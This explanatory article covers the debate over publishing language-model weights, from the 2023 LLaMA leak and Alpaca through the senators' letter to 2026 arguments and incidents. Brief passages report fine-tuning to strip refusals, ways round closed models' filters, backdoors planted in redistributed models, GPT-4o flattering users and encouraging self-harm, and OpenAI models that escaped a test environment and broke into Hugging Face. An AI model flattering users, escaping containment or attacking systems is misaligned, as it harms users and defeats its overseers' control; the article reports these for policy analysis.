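# The policy debate over open-weight language models since the LLaMA leak

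## What are model weights, and how did LLaMA's become public?

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. People who have the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it without the developer's help or permission. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for most of 2019, citing fears of misuse. The question of whether to publish weights reached a much wider public in March 2023, when the weights of LLaMA, which Facebook's owner Meta had meant for approved researchers, spread across the internet within days. By June two US senators had written to Meta about the leak. Since 2023 researchers, companies and legislators have argued over whether developers should publish the weights of capable models, and on what conditions.

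### Weights, fine-tuning and kinds of release

A language model takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It then adds that token to the text and predicts again. Each prediction takes a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation that are set during training. They start out random. A training program then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Engineers also call weights parameters and count them to express a model's size, so a "7B" model has about 7 billion.

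The code that carries out the calculation is short, and developers often publish it. Nearly all the expense of training goes into the weights.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Because it starts from weights that already work, it costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. A developer can use it to teach a model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Anyone else with the weights can also fine-tune the model, including to remove those refusals.

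With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's computers and the public sends requests through a website, app or programming interface. OpenAI offered GPT-3 and ChatGPT this way, which, as The Decoder pointed out, let the company control applications and filter out violent or sexual content. With gated access, the developer gives the weights only to people who apply or accept conditions. With an open-weight release, anyone can download them. Strictly defined, an "open-source" model also comes with enough code, information about the training data and legal freedom for others to study, change and share it. Many people use the term loosely for any model they can download, which causes a lot of confusion because such a model's training data may be secret and its licence may forbid some uses.

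### LLaMA as Meta announced it

Meta announced on 24 February 2023 that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, a set of four models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The code for running the models was open to everyone from the start, but people had to apply for the weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company chose a non-commercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and would grant access case by case to academics, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the same day that the company was "committed to this open model of research", as Fortune (2023) reported.

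The models were attractive because they performed well for their size. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most benchmarks. For example, on the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which they had a GPT-3 score, LLaMA-13B was ahead on five and behind on two, sometimes by a point or less. GPT-3 was also nearly three years old by then. The largest LLaMA was roughly level with the best models that Google and DeepMind had described, though a few points behind them on a broad test of academic knowledge.

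The small size was deliberate. For a fixed training budget, the usual advice was to build a larger model and stop training sooner. Touvron and colleagues instead trained small models for much longer than that advice recommended, on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens, because a smaller model costs less to run. They noted that the 13-billion-parameter version could run on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. Meta had in effect optimised LLaMA for people without data centres, but they had to apply for access.

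### The leak

Accounts differ by a day on when the leak began. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the first post at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday, 2 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* puts it on Friday, 3 March. Time zones don't explain the gap, because it was also Thursday in the United States at the time given in the Indian account. That account is more specific, naming the user ("llamanon"), the board and the thread, so the post probably dates from 2 March and its wider spread from 3 March.

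Llamanon posted a torrent on the technology board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Somebody then submitted a change to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, the code-hosting site, that would add the torrent in order to "save bandwidth".

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, published a full account of what happened next. Presser started the torrent, found that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. Presser had the weights within about half an hour and explained on Twitter how to do the same. Meta closed the link within two hours.

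Presser then copied the whole set to a commercial storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, which removed the usual obstacle to giving away very large files. In *llama-dl*, Presser (2023) logged the closure at 2:43 am US Central time and the finished mirror at 3:58 am. Other dates on the page suggest that this was the night of 4 to 5 March. Presser guessed from the popularity of a tweet that thousands of people used the mirror, but nobody published a count.

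This episode also shows that the leaked files were genuine. Presser pointed torrent software at the files from Meta's server, and it immediately began sharing them as complete copies, which it does only when every piece matches the torrent's.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice, in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the company's release strategy as a balance of "responsibility and openness". Guzman (2023) noted in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that the company said it would keep sharing models with researchers. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

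Meta also tried to have copies removed. On 6 March it sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero posted notice of one request on the page it concerned and asked Meta and the page's owner to respond in public. (Vice attributed a notice in almost the same words to GitHub.) In *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta asserted copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove Presser's page. GitHub applied the notice to that page and its whole network of copies, 403 repositories in all. Presser's page held only instructions and a short download script, so the takedown did not remove the weights, which were stored elsewhere.

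Meta apparently gave each approved applicant a unique link, which might have deterred a leak. The company could probably use the link to identify the leaker, and Presser expected it to do so. But tracing can help punish a leaker only after the weights are out. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

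### Why the models fitted on home computers

The size of a weights file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. Meta stored each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the largest model, with 65 billion weights, takes up about 130 GB. The exact counts from Touvron and colleagues add up to 117.4 billion weights across the four models, which should take up 234.8 GB. The download measured 235.2 GB, according to a later version of shawwn's instructions.

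Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each weight less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so converting the weights from 16 bits to 4 means rounding each one to the nearest of 16 levels. This cuts the file to a quarter of its size.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 13.4 GB | 3.4 GB |
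| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 26.0 GB | 6.5 GB |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 | 65.0 GB | 16.3 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 130.4 GB | 32.6 GB |

Actual 4-bit files are somewhat larger than this because they also store a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Even so, the two smaller models fit in an ordinary laptop's memory. GPT-3 at 16 bits would need 350 GB, which would take several data-centre GPUs costing $8,000 or more each.

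On 10 March, about a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA at 4-bit precision on a MacBook. The programmer Simon Willison had the 7-billion-parameter model working on his laptop that night and the 13-billion model the next morning. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) gave the file sizes as 4 GB and just under 8 GB, and said he had expected to wait years to run a model of GPT-3's class on a personal machine. Someone ran the 7-billion model on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, on 12 March, and someone else ran it on a phone the next day. These last two were demonstrations of little practical use. The Raspberry Pi took ten seconds per token, so a paragraph of 100 tokens would take about 17 minutes.

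Rounding the weights loses information and can reduce the model's quality. Willison (2023) wrote on 13 March, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, that he had yet to see a robust comparison between the 4-bit LLaMA-7B and the full-sized one. The approach remained in use. In November 2026, Willison described running a 27-billion-weight model from the Chinese Qwen series on a laptop, in *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*.

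### Alpaca

LLaMA was awkward to use at first because it continued text and did not reliably answer questions. To get an explanation of relativity, for example, a user had to type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish the sentence. Presser told an interviewer on 6 March that a clever research group would probably turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within a year or two.

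On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University presented *Alpaca*, a version of LLaMA-7B that followed instructions. They started with 175 examples of instructions and answers that people had written, then prompted text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, to produce more in the same style. They ended up with 52,000 examples for less than $500. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is a form of distillation. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the examples took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

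In blind comparisons, the graders preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. This is thin evidence that the two were equally good, because the graders were the five student authors, each test was a single exchange, and Taori and colleagues found Alpaca more prone to making things up (it gave the wrong capital for Tanzania). The cost figures are firmer and matter more for policy. Anyone who already had the weights could make a usable assistant for under $600, and Presser's first download of all four LLaMA models took 19 minutes. Training LLaMA-65B, by contrast, had taken Meta about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs. That is roughly a million GPU-hours, or about $2 million at the hourly rental rate Presser quoted.

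The Stanford group used LLaMA under Meta's research licence, barred commercial use of Alpaca, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. They added a filter and a watermark to their public demonstration, but acknowledged that people could get around both once they had the weights or trained a similar model. They later switched the demonstration off, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacy. The training data and the recipe stayed public. Within weeks, a Stanford graduate, Eric J. Wang, published a spinoff, Alpaca-LoRA, that could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

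### Why a published file cannot be recalled

A company that runs a closed model can change its filters, ban an account or withdraw the model, because every request passes through its computers. Someone running a downloaded model sends the developer nothing, and the copy works offline and does not expire. To reverse a release, the developer would have to find every copy and persuade or compel each holder to delete it, and one missed copy is enough for the model to spread again. Quantised and fine-tuned versions are even harder to find, because their contents differ from the original file and a scan for exact matches will miss them.

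In September 2026, Hugging Face, where Meta had sent its first takedown requests, was hosting *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF*, a user's conversion of the original 65-billion-parameter model into a current format. Meta may have stopped looking for copies after publishing better models, so this doesn't prove that it tried to remove the old weights and failed. Takedowns can also make a file harder to find without eliminating it, which may be enough for a developer if few people want the model.

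The permanence of released weights has uses as well as dangers. OpenAI retired text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can rerun Stanford's full comparison, but researchers can still run the LLaMA half.

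## What misuse did critics fear from LLaMA?

The earliest warnings were about fraud. When news of the leak broke, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea", according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Three months later, two US senators sent Meta a longer list of harms they feared and asked what it had done to prevent them.

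### Warnings and doubts in March 2023

A phishing message poses as someone the recipient trusts in order to get a password or money. A scammer working by hand can send one generic text to a million people or spend hours on a single victim. A language model could write a different message for each person, using what the scammer knows about them, and then answer their replies. Scammers could do this with ChatGPT too, but OpenAI could cut them off, whereas nobody could cut off a scammer running LLaMA at home.

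Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had a vaguer and potentially larger worry. Nobody knew everything these models could do, Clark wrote in a newsletter that CyberScoop quoted, so each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to discover "a genuinely dangerous feature". Clark also saw a "race to the bottom" in which companies gave up control over their models, with Meta using openness to stand out from its rivals. (Anthropic, which kept its own models closed, was one of those rivals.)

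Stella Biderman, whose non-profit lab EleutherAI itself published open models, told The Verge that the leak would make companies trust academics less and so make it harder for people to release things.

The Verge also cautioned that the leaked files would be of very little use to the average internet user, because LLaMA was hard to run and not tuned for conversation. This was true when the article appeared on 8 March, but within a week llama.cpp and Alpaca had reduced both problems, at least for the smallest model.

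Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, doubted that a wave of misuse was coming. They wrote that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been available for years, and that they knew of no documented malicious use except in a research study. They counted a use as malicious only if the user meant to harm the recipient, which excluded students' essays and search-engine spam. The press had reported plenty of those, so they thought it unlikely that malicious cases had escaped notice. Their explanation was that scammers and propagandists can already produce lies cheaply, and that the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for them.

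Narayanan and Kapoor soon qualified this argument. They had cited a paper by Cormac Herley, who claimed that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. They later added an objection from Jenna Burrell, who had found in years of field research that Nigerian scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. They also conceded that a personalised conversation can persuade people much better than a one-off message, and called this probably the biggest threat from language models in both fraud and disinformation. Ladish had made a similar prediction.

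As a test, they proposed that people rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still conspicuously absent after a few months. A colleague, Matt Salganik, asked whether malicious users might be harder to catch, and one of the two replied that software could detect machine-written text fairly well in bulk. This seems a better answer for public posts, which outsiders can collect, than for private emails.

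### The letter of 6 June 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, they warned that people could misuse LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment and obscene material involving children.

The senators acknowledged several benefits of openness. They wrote that open software and data can advance science and make technology more transparent, and that many experts had argued "compellingly" that a larger community could find and fix a model's vulnerabilities. Researchers with the full model can do work that is harder with closed systems such as GPT-4. The senators also worried that a few companies might dominate AI, and thought open models could help prevent it.

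Despite these benefits, the senators' main objection was that an open model "will always be available to bad actors", whereas the operator of a centralised model can update it when people abuse it. They limited the claim about central control to "this stage of technology's development". The argument doesn't depend on LLaMA being unusually dangerous, since it would apply to any downloadable model that is useful to criminals. The senators relied on examples for the separate question of how much harm to expect.

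### Which examples involved LLaMA?

| Example in the letter | System | How people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and sexual images, including deepfakes of real people | Stable Diffusion, an image generator | Open weights |
| Malware, phishing, financial fraud and obscene content involving children | ChatGPT | Closed service |
| A fraudulent note asking for money | LLaMA, compared with ChatGPT | Leaked weights |
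| Dating profiles and conversations | LLaMA | Leaked weights |
| A chatbot that its makers withdrew | Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA | Demonstration on Stanford's website |

The gravest examples came from systems other than LLaMA. Stable Diffusion makes pictures rather than text, but it is open, so its misuse is relevant to what people do with a model that nobody supervises. ChatGPT was closed, and the senators cited it to argue that if people abused even a supervised model, they would abuse an unsupervised one more. That argument is reasonable, but the ChatGPT cases also show that criminals didn't need open weights.

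The letter's one statistic is wrong. The senators wrote that pornographic deepfakes "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time", but the Fast Company headline they cited was about the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic ("96% of them are porn"). The figure came from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), which counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 13,254 were on dedicated deepfake pornography sites and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, which together make 96%. The researchers measured the share of women separately, using videos from five of the pornography sites (7,144 videos, according to Vice), and found that every subject was female.

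So the senators understated how one-sided the abuse was. The larger problem is the date, because a count from 2019 can't show what people did with Stable Diffusion, which came out in 2022. (By coincidence, ASIS International later reported that 96% of the downloadable deepfake image generators in one analysis targeted identifiable women.)

Ajder and colleagues gave better evidence for the senators' main argument in the same document. In June 2019, the makers of DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude images of women from ordinary photographs, took their website offline within days of its launch after a critical news story. But they could not undo the release, because other people kept repackaging the software and sharing it through code repositories and torrent sites. Two new services also opened that charged for a supposedly improved version.

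The senators said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the author pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, but that LLaMA wrote it. They also said that LLaMA gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. They cited no source for the comparison and did not say who ran the test, which of the four LLaMA models they meant, or what it wrote.

The result is plausible because the raw LLaMA had not been trained to refuse requests, but it is weak evidence of danger. A fraudster can write such a note unaided in a minute or two, and a ChatGPT user could probably have got one by leaving out the word "pretending". Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed to work by Daniel Kang and others, who got past the content filters of closed models to generate misinformation.

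The senators overstated the Tinder example when they wrote that people had used LLaMA to "automate conversations" on the dating app. Their source, Vice's *People Trying to Use Facebook’s Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*, described a chatbot whose users had to copy its suggestions into Tinder by hand. Its creator, Alfredo Ortega, thought automation was "just a matter of time". The bot was poor at flirting, and it was unclear whether it had got anyone a date. In Vice's tests, GPT-4, a closed model, wrote better Tinder profiles.

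Alpaca's withdrawal is the hardest example to classify. The senators attributed it to "incorrect information and troubling responses" and cited Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs*. They left out the costs, which are in the headline, and Gizmodo had also reported that there was no word on exactly what went wrong. Taori and colleagues cited hosting costs, the inadequate filter, and having mostly achieved their aim of making the research accessible. The filter's failings partly support the senators, but factual errors were not among the group's reasons. The Stanford researchers could switch the demonstration off because it ran under their control, so the episode is an example of the central control that the senators preferred.

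By June, the senators had found no malicious use of LLaMA to cite, although Narayanan and Kapoor's few months were nearly over. Three months is a short time for investigators to trace a crime to a particular model, and reports of misuse came later. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), for instance, relayed researchers' findings that criminals were using Llama and other open models for scams and phishing.

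### Was Meta careless, or was openness the problem?

One of Blumenthal and Hawley's two accusations was that Meta had restricted access to LLaMA but enforced the restriction poorly. The press release *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) put this accusation first, stating that the company's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". In their letter, the senators wrote that Meta seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk that the model would spread. They complained that its research paper and model card (a published document on a model's uses, tests and limits) did not consider the ethics of a public release and contained little about preventing abuse beyond measurements of bias. They added that OpenAI had documented ChatGPT and GPT-4 much more extensively.

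The speed of the leak supports this accusation. The Decoder also noted numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta had granted access without much questioning, though these are only anecdotes. Stricter vetting might not have helped much, because a gated release fails if a single recipient leaks the files. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would have been 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A co-author of *The LLaMA is out of the bag* thought that thousands of people had access and that a leak was therefore very likely. If so, Meta should have foreseen it, as the senators argued, but the remedy would have been to send the weights to far fewer people or to nobody.

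The other accusation was that publishing the weights of a capable model is dangerous even if the developer has assessed every risk and published the results. The senators blurred the difference between the two accusations by calling Meta's distribution "unrestrained and permissive", even though applicants had needed approval. They also put the word "leak" in quotation marks and observed that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success. They implied that Meta had not much minded losing control of the files, but offered no evidence that it wanted them to get out.

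Their nine questions, due for answer by 15 June, covered both accusations. On the handling of the release, they asked:

- what risk assessments Meta had made, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria
- what it had done since the leak to track misuse and limit the damage
- whether it had considered giving researchers access through a programming interface, or in a restricted environment on its own systems

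They asked whether Meta had any guideline for withholding a model, for example above a certain size or level of ability, and what it had done in training to prevent people from abusing LLaMA after its release. No developer could have given a reassuring answer about training, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The last two questions were about privacy, including whether Meta had trained LLaMA on its customers' data from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

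### Replies to the senators

Open-source developers and their allies reacted angrily in interviews with VentureBeat. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open replica of LLaMA's training data, called the letter a "misguided attempt" to limit access to a new technology. Prakash had helped create a widely used anti-spam system and was confident that spammers would not use language models, because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. His argument is good for bulk spam but not for the personalised phishing Ladish raised, because a scammer might pay more per message for a better chance of success.

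Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam and wanted rules for everyone who develops or uses large models, but did not consider this release "an unacceptable risk". One reason was that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models, though size is a poor guide, since LLaMA-13B had beaten the far larger GPT-3 on most tests. Manning's stronger reason was that a laboratory backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had just released a better model, Falcon, so withholding LLaMA would have done little to slow the technology's spread. This suggests that the leak made capable open models available some months earlier.

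Some replies were about motives. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, compared the situation to Microsoft's old campaign against the Linux operating system and thought that Microsoft, acting through OpenAI, was "running scared". Neither produced evidence of coordination, though closed developers stood to gain from limits on open ones.

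Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the senators' letter as a way of governing. He called it "politics of intimidation" because it proposed no rule but carried an implied "or else." He worried that legislators might next press the companies that host open models or do business with their makers, and so regulate open source without passing a law. The letter gives this reading some support, since Blumenthal and Hawley mentioned both pending legislation and the federal consent order that Meta was already under. But asking a large company about a foreseeable loss of control is also an ordinary part of oversight.

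If the letter was meant to intimidate Meta, it failed. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the letter, but he reaffirmed an "open science-based approach" at a staff meeting that week. A week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use, and Meta released Llama 2 in July.

Meta does not appear to have published a written answer to the nine questions. Blumenthal mentioned none when he recalled the letter at a hearing on 25 July, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He acknowledged that Meta had documented its safety work more fully for the second version, but suspected that business decisions were driving the company's agenda. Meta had partly answered the charge of carelessness, but it had also chosen to make the second version widely available, which the senators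 had called dangerous when the first version leaked.

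## What is the case for publishing weights?

Supporters of open release, with whom Meta sided when it released Llama 2 widely, make four main arguments. Outsiders can study a published model and fix its flaws. Competition from published models limits the power of a few firms. Users with their own copy keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier. Defenders of computer systems need models as capable as those the attackers have. Some good evidence supports each argument, but several of the benefits don't require giving the weights to everyone.

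### Outsiders can study and repair a model

A developer's staff can't think of every test, and they may be reluctant to publicise bad results. Outsiders who have the weights can run their own experiments and build their own fixes. In an early example, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland developed a hidden statistical mark to identify machine-written text (*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, 2023). They tested it on OPT, a family of language models whose weights Meta had published in 2022.

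Before a model picks its next token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The Maryland program uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which puts a share of the vocabulary on a "green list". The program adds a constant to the score of every green token. A constant of 2 makes a green token about 7.4 times as likely as before, relative to tokens off the list. Where only one continuation makes sense, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the constant hardly affects the choice, so the text still reads normally.

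A detector recreates the green lists and counts the green tokens, which it can do without the model. If the list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, ordinary text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. The detector calculates how far the actual number, G, exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In one example, γ was a quarter, so a 36-token passage should have had about 9 green tokens by chance. It had 28, which would happen by chance about 6 times in 100 trillion. In a test on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, the detector caught 98.4% at a threshold (z above 4) that should wrongly flag about 3 human texts in 100,000.

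Published weights made this work easy but weren't strictly necessary. The researchers only needed to see the model's token scores and change them before it picked a token, and a company could allow both through a programming interface.

The watermark was designed for closed models. *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains that the user of an open model controls the program that picks the tokens and can leave the watermark out. This is the best objection to the argument about repair, because even if outsiders find a fix, nobody can make every holder of the weights apply it.

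Some researchers have tried to build the watermark into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) compared the existing methods and concluded that none was truly durable. *OpenMarkX*'s method lasted longer than earlier ones, but after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning it detected only 37% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 5% of unmarked ones. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports better resistance to fine-tuning and paraphrasing.

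### Competition limits the power of a few firms

Zuckerberg argued for wide access to superintelligence in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He thought businesses and governments would likewise check one another if they all had the technology. But open weights are only one way to provide that access, and much of the essay is about AI agents that Meta itself would run for billions of people.

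The economic argument is more specific to open weights. Seven platforms offered Meta's large model Muse Spark Open on the day of its release in October 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Because they all sell the same model, a customer who dislikes one platform's price can move to another without changing much else. Open models can also put pressure on the price of closed ones. In an interview for *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Michele Catasta welcomed the "price pressure" that Chinese open models could apply. He is president of Replit, whose software-building service runs on other companies' models.

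The main objection is that publishing weights spreads the ability to use a model much more than the ability to train the next one. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wanted the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars on American open models, partly because some open-weight labs struggle to raise capital. If such labs fail, users will depend on whichever large companies or governments are still willing to pay for training and publish the weights.

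People with equal access to weights can still have unequal power, because someone with more computers can run more copies. Zuckerberg relied on this when he argued that defenders, with more computing power, would outmatch criminals using the same models. Large companies would have the same advantage over individuals.

### Users keep control of their data and their supply

Customers of a closed model send their data to the supplier and rely on it to keep the model available. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over security concerns, Forlini reported. The interruption was short for at least one of them, since Hugging Face was trying to use a Fable model in July, but anyone whose product relied on the models in June needed a substitute quickly. A company running an open model on its own computers would not have lost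 it this way.

A local copy can also keep confidential information in the building. A hospital could have a model summarise patients' records without sending them to anyone, and could check this by disconnecting the machine from the internet.

However, large models are expensive to run. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, which take up 1,632 GB at 16 bits. Meta advertised that the model could run on two Apple Mac Studio desktops. These have at most 1,024 GB of memory combined, so the weights have to be quantised, in practice to 8 bits or fewer. A customer who can't afford such machines will probably rent the model from a platform, which again means sending data to a supplier, though there are more to choose from.

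Closed services might also become more private. Zuckerberg promised a mode in which even Meta couldn't see what people told their agents. Users would have to trust that promise, and at the time Meta AI's policies let the company train on nearly every interaction, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

People who download a model have to trust others too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) warned that open models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution. Anyone along the way could add a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

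### Defenders need models as capable as attackers'

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with leading closed models. This involved submitting real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the filters could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker.

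*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It ran the model on its own computers, so none of the attacker's data or the credentials in the log left the company. The attacker turned out to be a combination of OpenAI models, including an unreleased prototype, that had escaped from a test environment. Keeping those models' weights private had not prevented the attack.

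The incident is good evidence that filters on closed models can obstruct defenders while they are responding to an attack, but weaker evidence that defenders need *public* weights. Anthropic could give vetted security teams a version with fewer filters, although a team would need approval before an attack and would still have to send its data outside the organisation. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Zuckerberg later cited the incident as an example of using open models "to patch vulnerabilities", but Hugging Face had described using GLM-5.2 to analyse the log.

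The larger difficulty is that attackers can download the same model. Defenders gain more than attackers only if they find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them. A large company may manage this, but a small organisation with no security staff may install a fix months after criminals have learned of the flaw.

### Which benefits need published weights?

Much of what supporters want from open release requires less than publication.

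| Aim | Least access that would be enough |
|---|---|
| Test a model's answers | An ordinary programming interface |
| Develop a watermark | An interface that exposes the token scores and lets researchers change them |
| Study the model's internal calculations, or test whether fine-tuning removes its safeguards | Access to the weights on the developer's own computers |
| Repeat an experiment after the developer retires the model | A copy in an independent archive |
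| Keep confidential data in-house | A private copy under contract |
| Let anyone adapt, host or study the model without permission | Published weights |

The developer decides who gets researcher access, and it can turn down its critics, forbid an embarrassing experiment or end the arrangement. Researchers who download a model need no approval, and others can check their results on the same weights. Casper and colleagues credited the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

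Zuckerberg himself proposed a form of limited access in which companies would give the US government copies of their most advanced models during training, so that it could secure critical systems before the models came out. Developers can also limit access at first and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommended research on such staged releases because they let a developer notice unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

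### How far does the comparison with open-source software go?

Supporters often compare open weights to open-source software, which runs much of the internet. Zuckerberg wrote that widely used open-source systems had proved more secure because more people could find vulnerabilities and users could easily upgrade.

A model's weights are harder to inspect than source code. If a login program accepts any password longer than 100 characters, a programmer can read the code, find the faulty line, work out its effect and correct it without touching the rest. No single number among a model's weights contains a rule such as "refuse to help with fraud". Researchers with the weights can measure and alter what happens inside the model as it answers, but they still learn about its behaviour mostly by testing it. Thousands of people could examine a model and miss a backdoor that responds only to one obscure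 phrase.

Training data and training code are closer to source code than weights are, because they determine what the weights become. People can download and alter Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta released in August 2026, but they don't get everything that went into making it, as The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) noted. Casper and colleagues argued that a science of managing open models' risks also needs openness about methods and evaluations.

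The comparison is weakest when it comes to fixes. A software flaw usually endangers the person running the software, so that person has a reason to install the fix. But if a model's flaw is that it helps users write malware, a criminal has good reason to keep the old version after the developer publishes a safer one.

Casper and colleagues illustrated the difference with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It did not have that option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

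The comparison between weights and software is stronger on economics. One organisation can pay the high cost of developing either, and many others can then build on it at little extra cost.

### The open letter of 24 July 2026

In July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open models, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They made the software comparison and versions of all four arguments. They added that open weights let organisations use cheap, specialised models for routine work and save the most advanced ones for hard problems.

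The signatories also argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If everyone relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. Three days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its models played a part in the Hugging Face attack. The attack was a fresh example of closed models failing dangerously, although an outsider did detect the intrusion.

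They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks": once the weights are out, the developer loses control of them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They considered prohibition the wrong response. They asked policymakers to:

- expand access to computing power for startups and researchers
- invest in shared datasets, tools and tests
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models
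- deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted rules, without restricting distillation in general

They also favoured protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This fits badly with their concession about control, because the developer can no longer withdraw a model once someone has demonstrated the harm it caused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that broad access might well help attackers more than defenders.

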